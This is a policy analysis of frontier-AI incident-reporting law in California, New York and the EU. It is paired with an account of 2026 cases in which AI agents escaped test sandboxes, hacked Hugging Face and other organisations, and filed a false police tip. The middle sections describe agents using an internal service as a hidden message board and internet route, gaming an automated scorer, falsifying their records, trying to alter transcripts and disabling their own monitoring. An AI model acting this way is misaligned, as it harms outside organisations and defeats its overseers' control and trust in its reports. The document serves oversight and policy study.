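Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, in the Code or in guidance on Article 55, how companies should report serious incidents that happen during tests before release. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

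## What do California, New York and the US federal government require?

California is home to several of the world's largest AI companies, and its main law on the most advanced models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Like the EU's rules, it requires developers to report certain incidents to the authorities and publish some of their safety arrangements. But it covers far fewer incidents and lets developers describe in very general terms how they would respond to one. Earlier drafts of the law were stricter on both points.

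### What developers must publish under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

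A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the risks of using models internally, and "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents".

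The law does not specify what the description of incident response must contain. A developer need not disclose what would trigger a response, who would decide on it or whether the developer can withdraw a model. The summary of a response plan that OpenAI published in May would probably satisfy the law, although it gives no condition for withdrawing a model.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company can use it, so a model used only by its developer's staff needs no transparency report. Large developers instead send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) confidential summaries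 of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. They don't have to send the full text to the state, whereas under the EU's Code of Practice developers give the AI Office an unredacted framework.

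SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also covers statements outside the required documents, so it could apply to a blog post in which a company falsely claimed to have tested an emergency shutdown designed to prevent a catastrophe.

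Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. A large developer also faces a penalty if it breaks its own framework, which gives its promises legal force but makes vague promises safer for the company. For example, a developer that takes a day to withdraw a dangerous model runs a much greater risk of a penalty if it promised to do so within four hours than if it promised only an "appropriate" response.

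### Which incidents developers must report

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't include deception during a test designed to provoke it.

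A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

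Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. In the example of the coding agent that breaks into a water company, a developer that had signed the EU's Code would have to report the break-in within five days. California probably wouldn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. If the agent had ruined the pumps and a hospital patient had died as a result, the developer might have to report a loss of control by 25 March, 15 days after it confirmed the agent's role. But SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer could argue that an agent working on a customer's task had never escaped control.

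If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in the legislature's lower house, proposed this faster deadline, giving the example of a developer discovering that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon. But the final rule applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require actual harm. Read literally, the rule may not cover a weapon that nobody has used yet.

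Reports also require little detail. A developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and say whether it involved internal use. It does not have to explain the cause or what it did in response, and it can choose whether to amend the report when it learns more. Cal OES could therefore receive a report of a death without learning whether the model was still in use.

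Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review the developers' reports, but it can decide whether to review the public's.

### How the shutdown provisions disappeared

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after his stricter bill, SB 1047, failed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely. It would also have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train.

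Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill applied strict standards to the largest models even for basic uses, while smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. SB 53 had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing centre until Wiener expanded it in July to put many of the group's ideas into law, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

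The text that the Assembly committee considered on 16 July would have required large developers to publish, "in specific detail", how they would monitor for critical safety incidents and respond to them, including whom they would notify and when. The committee's amendments added a requirement to disclose whether the developer could promptly shut down the copies of a model that it owned and controlled. A developer that could not do this could have complied by saying so. The requirement did not apply to open-weight models.

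The amendments would also have required developers to publish their thresholds for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk, and what they would do when a model reached each one. Developers would have had to report to the state the first time a model reached a threshold.

By September, these provisions had gone. The committee's September 2025 analysis attributes the narrowing of the bill to opponents' concerns, and the law that Newsom signed on 29 September kept the weaker wording:

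| Subject | July 2025 text with the committee's amendments | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and response | Detailed procedures, including whom the developer will notify and when | How the developer approaches identifying and responding to incidents |
| Shutdown | Whether the developer can promptly shut down copies it owns and controls | No requirement |
| Danger thresholds | What the developer will do at each one, and a report to the state when a model first reaches one | How the developer defines thresholds and applies safeguards |
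| Unauthorised access to weights | Any case is an incident | An incident only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | An incident if it causes death, injury or property damage | An incident only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception by a model | An incident unless a test was designed to provoke it | It must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Published | Summaries sent to Cal OES in confidence |
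| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | No requirement |

The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the changes followed lobbying by the technology industry, but Anthropic supported the bill.

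The change to internal risk assessments removed information the public would otherwise have received about unreleased models. According to the July analysis, the most serious risks might emerge well before a model's release, and outside experts should be able to study them. Under the final law, those experts receive this information only if a developer volunteers it or officials pass on the summary.

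### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York has followed it closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the Act into line with California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

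New York also puts the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which must publish and follow safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state's Department of Financial Services can make detailed rules and enforce them.

The most important difference is the deadline. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Under the terms agreed in December 2025, New York's period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. A company that took ten days to determine this could therefore report on the thirteenth day and still meet the deadline.

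New York and California both use the term "critical safety incident", and the California committee found the two states' definitions similar in July 2025, before either bill was final. If New York interprets the term as narrowly as California does, its shorter deadline will lead to faster reports of deaths and disasters but no reports of break-ins that hurt nobody. The department's rules could therefore matter as much as the 72-hour deadline.

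New York's lawmakers also dropped the original bill's independent audits and whistleblower protections and lowered its maximum fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Those had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Illinois has since enacted a similar law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

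### The federal government's voluntary framework

Federal policy relies mainly on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Also in June 2026, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models.

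In early November, the administration was still refusing to publish information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging what developers have agreed to, or whether they keep cooperating after a model's release. Access before release would not in any case show the government a failure that appeared months later, unless the developer had also agreed to report it.

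Federal rules could eventually replace part of California's system. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Wiley notes that the Trump administration wants comprehensive federal legislation instead of a patchwork of state laws. Cal OES can also let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents if it is at least substantially equivalent to California's. That standard could be a guidance document and need not require any report to California. But once a developer tells Cal OES that it will follow the standard, failing to do so breaks state law, even if the standard is voluntary under federal law.

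### What the public can see

The public can read developers' frameworks, the reasons for any material changes and the transparency reports they publish with new models, all with redactions. SB 53 gives the public almost no information after an incident. It exempts incident reports, summaries about internal use and employees' whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets people request documents from the state.

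The California Legislature reasoned that publishing these reports could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. This is a strong reason for secrecy while a weakness can still be exploited, but the exemption has no time limit, so it still applies after the developer has fixed the problem. Officials can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

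From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. Cal OES will combine and anonymise the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on what whistleblowers have disclosed.

The first Cal OES report may be hard to interpret because the law defines an incident so narrowly. If the report lists no incidents, that could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell just outside the definition, or that developers failed to report incidents. If it does list any, it won't identify the companies involved, and the law does not require Cal OES to describe how they responded.

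### Is transparency enough?

Supporters of SB 53 argue that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. Newsom's expert group also hoped that disclosure would make companies compete to be safer, because outsiders would notice any that fell behind.

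Some of the people making this case helped to design the policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, co-led Newsom's expert group and now works for Anthropic. But Singer and colleagues still want California to strengthen independent assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Critics think the state gave up too much. In July 2025, the Assembly committee argued that letting companies assess themselves was like letting students grade their own exams. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen,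 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

The evidence dilemma is a good reason to give companies some freedom in choosing their safeguards, but it doesn't justify collecting so little evidence when those safeguards fail. A break-in that injures nobody can reveal the same weakness as one that kills someone, and lawmakers could learn from it before anyone dies. The deleted shutdown disclosure would have shown which developers could already shut down their models, without making any company build a new system. That information would be useful now that California is considering a shutdown requirement.

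### California's proposed shutdown power

On 18 September 2026, after a series of break-ins by AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend tougher rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he asked how the state could require a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He also wanted developers to report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including break-ins like the recent ones. *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) notes that the order itself did not require any company to build a kill switch.

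The recommendations came out on 18 November. They would require developers to prepare procedures for shutting down their models and have those procedures verified, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut them down, and developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The experts also want the state to license auditors, extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, and gain the power to limit the use of AI to design more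 powerful AI.

These are still proposals. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

A shutdown demonstration would be much better evidence than the statement the legislature deleted in 2025, but it would need to cover copies of the model on partners' clouds and copies used by the developer's own staff. The state would also have to decide whether to publish the results. If it treated them like incident reports, officials would know which companies could shut down their models, but the businesses and hospitals that depend on those models would not know how suddenly they might lose access.

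## What did the incidents of 2026 reveal about disclosure?

The break-ins that led California to consider a shutdown power also show how long developers took to notice the problem and then to tell anyone. During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly while the companies were testing the agents. The table gives four dates for each main case, with the number of days since the event began in brackets. Where only the month of the event is known, the number is a minimum, counted from the last day of that month.

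| Case | Happened | Developer noticed | Developer told those affected | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July (8–9) | 20 July (9) | 21 July (10) |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September (84) | 23 September (97) |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From mid-May | Unknown, reportedly weeks before the public | Unknown | 4 September (about 112) |
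| Anthropic: three intrusions | From April | 24 July (85 or more) | 27 July (88 or more) | 30 July (91 or more) |
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | August (182 or more) | By 9 September | 9 September (221 or more) |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Reportedly late September | Unknown | 9 October (70 or more) |
| Meta: one company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August |
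| Google: three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |

After Anthropic found its first three intrusions, it took three days to contact the organisations and six to tell the public. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, when nobody was checking for intrusions. The Medicare delay is harder to explain because the date OpenAI noticed the incident is missing. If OpenAI knew in June, it waited almost three months to tell the Australian government. If it found out in early September, it reported quickly but its monitoring had failed. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident would help only in the first case.

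### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the agents used Artifactory first to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. They found Hugging Face users' access keys, broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, also took part.

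OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
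- On 8 July, the agents regained internet access through Artifactory and set up a new message board.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

OpenAI staff noticed the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about it or see why it mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's monitoring therefore picked up part of the problem, but the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

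The alert that finally started the investigation came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's cloud storage and gained control of one of its server clusters. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face access keys among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

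Shutting the models down took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had been shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. The last known shutdown came ten days after the alert, even though no customers or partner clouds were involved. Anthropic, by comparison, cut off its customers' access to Fable 5 in one evening.

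OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account, on 21 July, that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was accurate, but the account omitted the earlier warnings, which OpenAI disclosed 36 days later in the technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concluded from that report that the company's monitoring had been inadequate. Hugging Face also had to correct its account. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it later clarified that the whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days and that the agents had been inside its systems for about two and a half of them.

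### What METR found

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

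METR's findings changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI had said that the models were looking for solutions to the test. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers.

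In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had made the record of their actions inaccurate. All of these were small trials. Some agents tried to alter past transcripts, but METR did not see any succeed. The trials still matter for disclosure because developers reconstruct incidents from records like these.

OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the investigation did not cover, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had spread and whether the planned fixes were adequate. METR therefore did not check OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that it had noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used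 roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, partly because the amount of material forced it to delegate much of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents".

On the web forum LessWrong, some commenters objected that *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* had too small a team and too narrow a scope. One argued that the report should not be called independent because OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite METR back. METR acknowledged that it had been aware that it might discourage companies from bringing in investigators, but stood by its conclusions. The finding about motive supports METR on this point, since it contradicted what OpenAI had already published.

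### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

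The public learned of the break-in from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported his complaint that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. But OpenAI had told the government 13 days before he made it public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays within the government too.

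In another case, OpenAI at first decided not to tell the public. From mid-May, its agents posted thousands of messages on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages, counted roughly 17,000 posts, and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly known for weeks. It said it hadn't disclosed the episode because the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared", quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

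An incident's similarity to others is a weak reason not to disclose it. From repeated reports of the same fault, outsiders can learn that it is common or that the developer's fix did not work. The agents used the wiki in the same month that other OpenAI agents began leaving messages in Artifactory, and an outsider who knew of both would have had reason to doubt that the Hugging Face attack was an isolated event.

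OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such incidents. On 16 September it published six cases and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The six cases were the first reports under the framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

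*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical", but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. On 20 October it reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two recent cases, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026).

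The framework has given the public much more information than before, but OpenAI still chooses what to disclose. The number of published cases is therefore a poor way to compare its safety with that of a company that publishes fewer.

### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after the announcement. Anthropic also stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and by the next day it had identified three intrusions.

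In all three incidents, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did have access after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose access keys Mythos 5 then used. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

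Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic had not searched its records, the intrusions might never have become public.

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that its first search had missed a set of test runs and that in August it had found a fourth intrusion, dating from January. After finding it, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It could do this because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted its test records after 30 days, it would have had no trace of the January intrusion by August.

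Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developer intends. It argued that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they had acted recklessly. It also reported in September, but not in July, that Opus 4.7 had deleted records from the company it attacked.

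Anthropic blamed its overconfident first explanation partly on its wish to disclose quickly. OpenAI's early account of why its agents acted as they did was also incomplete. The companies' dates and lists of affected systems proved more reliable than their explanations. A developer could therefore publish the basic facts within days, leave the causes open and correct the account later. Affected organisations need the facts first because they have to replace stolen passwords whatever caused the model's behaviour.

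### The false police tip, and cases at Meta and Google

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this and other unintended actions on 9 October and called the impact minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The harm was small because a filter or a person on the receiving end marked the tip as spam. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person long before Anthropic noticed.

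CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents. Four competing developers had the same kind of failure, so poor isolation of tests looks like an industry-wide weakness.

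### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced new ways to detect and stop misbehaving agents. Most of Anthropic's measures appear in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitors that read the chain of thought in training and tests with tools, for its more capable models | A real-time classifier for attempts to escape a test, and wider review of internal agents' records |
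| Stopping an agent | Staff pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes | The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person |
| Internet access | Limited to approved destinations | None by default in cybersecurity tests; from October, no live access in any internal evaluation |
| Responsibility | A plan that will specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it | Rules that outside testers must accept before using unreleased models with reduced safeguards |
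| Publication | A framework for reporting misbehaviour | A regular process, with criteria for what to report and when |

In late August, OpenAI was still building tools to halt tests across the company, as well as a system to end a test if the staff on call did not respond. It called fully automatic shutdown for severe problems an "end goal" but gave no date.

The difference in how the two companies stop an agent matters because agents work fast. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC. By 04:38, one of Hugging Face's servers had returned confidential information, and by 05:04 the stolen keys were on the message board. If OpenAI's monitors had first detected a problem at the upload, OpenAI could have met its 30-minute target for sending an alert and still sent it after the agents had shared the keys.

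OpenAI responds that its current monitors would have caught the agents' earlier activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI also used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring it relied on in its investigation. A test on the same incident is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch a different attack. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff let the test continue.

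Anthropic's approach particularly suits tests, because ending one by mistake does little harm. It still depends on the classifier detecting the problem. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. But a separate monitor that reviews records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led that monitor to treat the internet as simulated.

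Anthropic also now expects outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task is possible, and tell the model which systems it may attack. Impossible tasks had been a large part of OpenAI's problem. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

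### Is "post-deployment" the right place to start?

As far as the published accounts show, none of the cases in the table involved a product that a customer was using. The intrusions by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models happened in tests, as did the one at Hugging Face. The Medicare case involved a research model, and the Philadelphia tip came to light in a review of evaluations and internal use. Even a definition of deployment that includes use by a company's own staff excludes models still being trained or tested.

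Both companies already monitored much of their internal activity, but their monitoring had gaps where these incidents happened. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the ExploitGym tests. For most tests, Anthropic reviewed only a sample of the records, after the tests had run. It acknowledged that its security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Tests also needed monitoring more than products did, because the companies had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do.

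Monitoring should therefore begin when a model first gets tools that could affect outside systems, even if that is before release. OpenAI's new rule comes close to this for its more capable models. A disclosure that covers only released products would omit most of what went wrong in 2026.

These cases don't show how often models misbehave in public products. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it added ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but its large search covered its own tests, training and related logs. The companies may have found no similar cases among customers partly because of where they looked.

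### Did anyone have to report these incidents?

The next table shows how each case became public and whether the law required a report. The legal assessments apply the Californian and EU definitions to the published facts. No court has ruled on them.

| Case | How it became public | Reportable in California? | Reportable under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the break-in, then OpenAI identified its own models | No, according to the state | Probably, if the rules cover tests |
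| Medicare portal | Australia's prime minister announced it | No | Possibly, if the rules cover tests |
| German wiki | Outside researchers exposed it | No | Probably not |
| Anthropic's intrusions | Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily | No | Probably for the most serious, if the rules cover tests |
| False police tip | Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily | No | No |

The definition in California's SB 53 excludes almost all of these incidents because nobody was hurt and none caused close to $1 billion in damage. The law's clause on deception is the closest match, because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their records. But METR found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

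The EU's Code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Its five-day limit would have expired on 25 July for OpenAI and 29 July for Anthropic, counting from when each learned of its models' role. Both companies contacted the organisations affected well within that time, which suggests the limit is workable. For the Medicare portal, nobody can calculate the deadline without knowing when OpenAI found out. Any duty to report also depends on the Act's disputed research exemption.

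Nearly everything the public knows about these cases therefore came from people outside the companies or from disclosures that no incident-reporting law clearly required. Voluntary disclosure worked best when another company had already disclosed an incident. Anthropic's review came two days after OpenAI's announcement and uncovered break-ins that nobody had detected. Disclosure worked worst in the wiki case, when OpenAI was already under pressure over Hugging Face and had the most to lose from another embarrassing story.

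### California's suit against OpenAI

Despite SB 53's narrow definition, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

In August, OpenAI described the agents' actions in the attack as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. It said the agents had combined previously unknown software flaws to escape a sandbox that OpenAI had tested, and stressed that the attack did not affect its customers' data. But it accepted that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot".

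The unknown flaws help OpenAI's case, since it could hardly have repaired flaws that nobody had found. They matter less to whether OpenAI should have restarted the tests on 7 July. By then, responders knew that agents had used Artifactory to communicate and move through the network, and had found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the same history.

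Much of the public evidence about those warnings comes from OpenAI's own report. If frank reports make lawsuits easier, companies may publish less after the next incident, unless the law requires them to report the same facts.

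## Does publishing these details help attackers?

California's suit against OpenAI gives companies a legal reason to say less after an incident. They also have a security reason, because attackers could learn from the details. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged gaps in how it monitors its internal agents but left the specific weaknesses out of the public version, according to the blog rud.is (2026). Whether such an omission is justified depends on what an attacker could do with the missing details and who else needs them.

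### The case for secrecy

The argument for secrecy has three premises: attackers would use the details, the added risk exceeds the benefit to the public, and regulators can do the checking in private.

METR produced some of the best evidence that details help attackers. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An attacker with a full description of that infrastructure would have had a much easier job.

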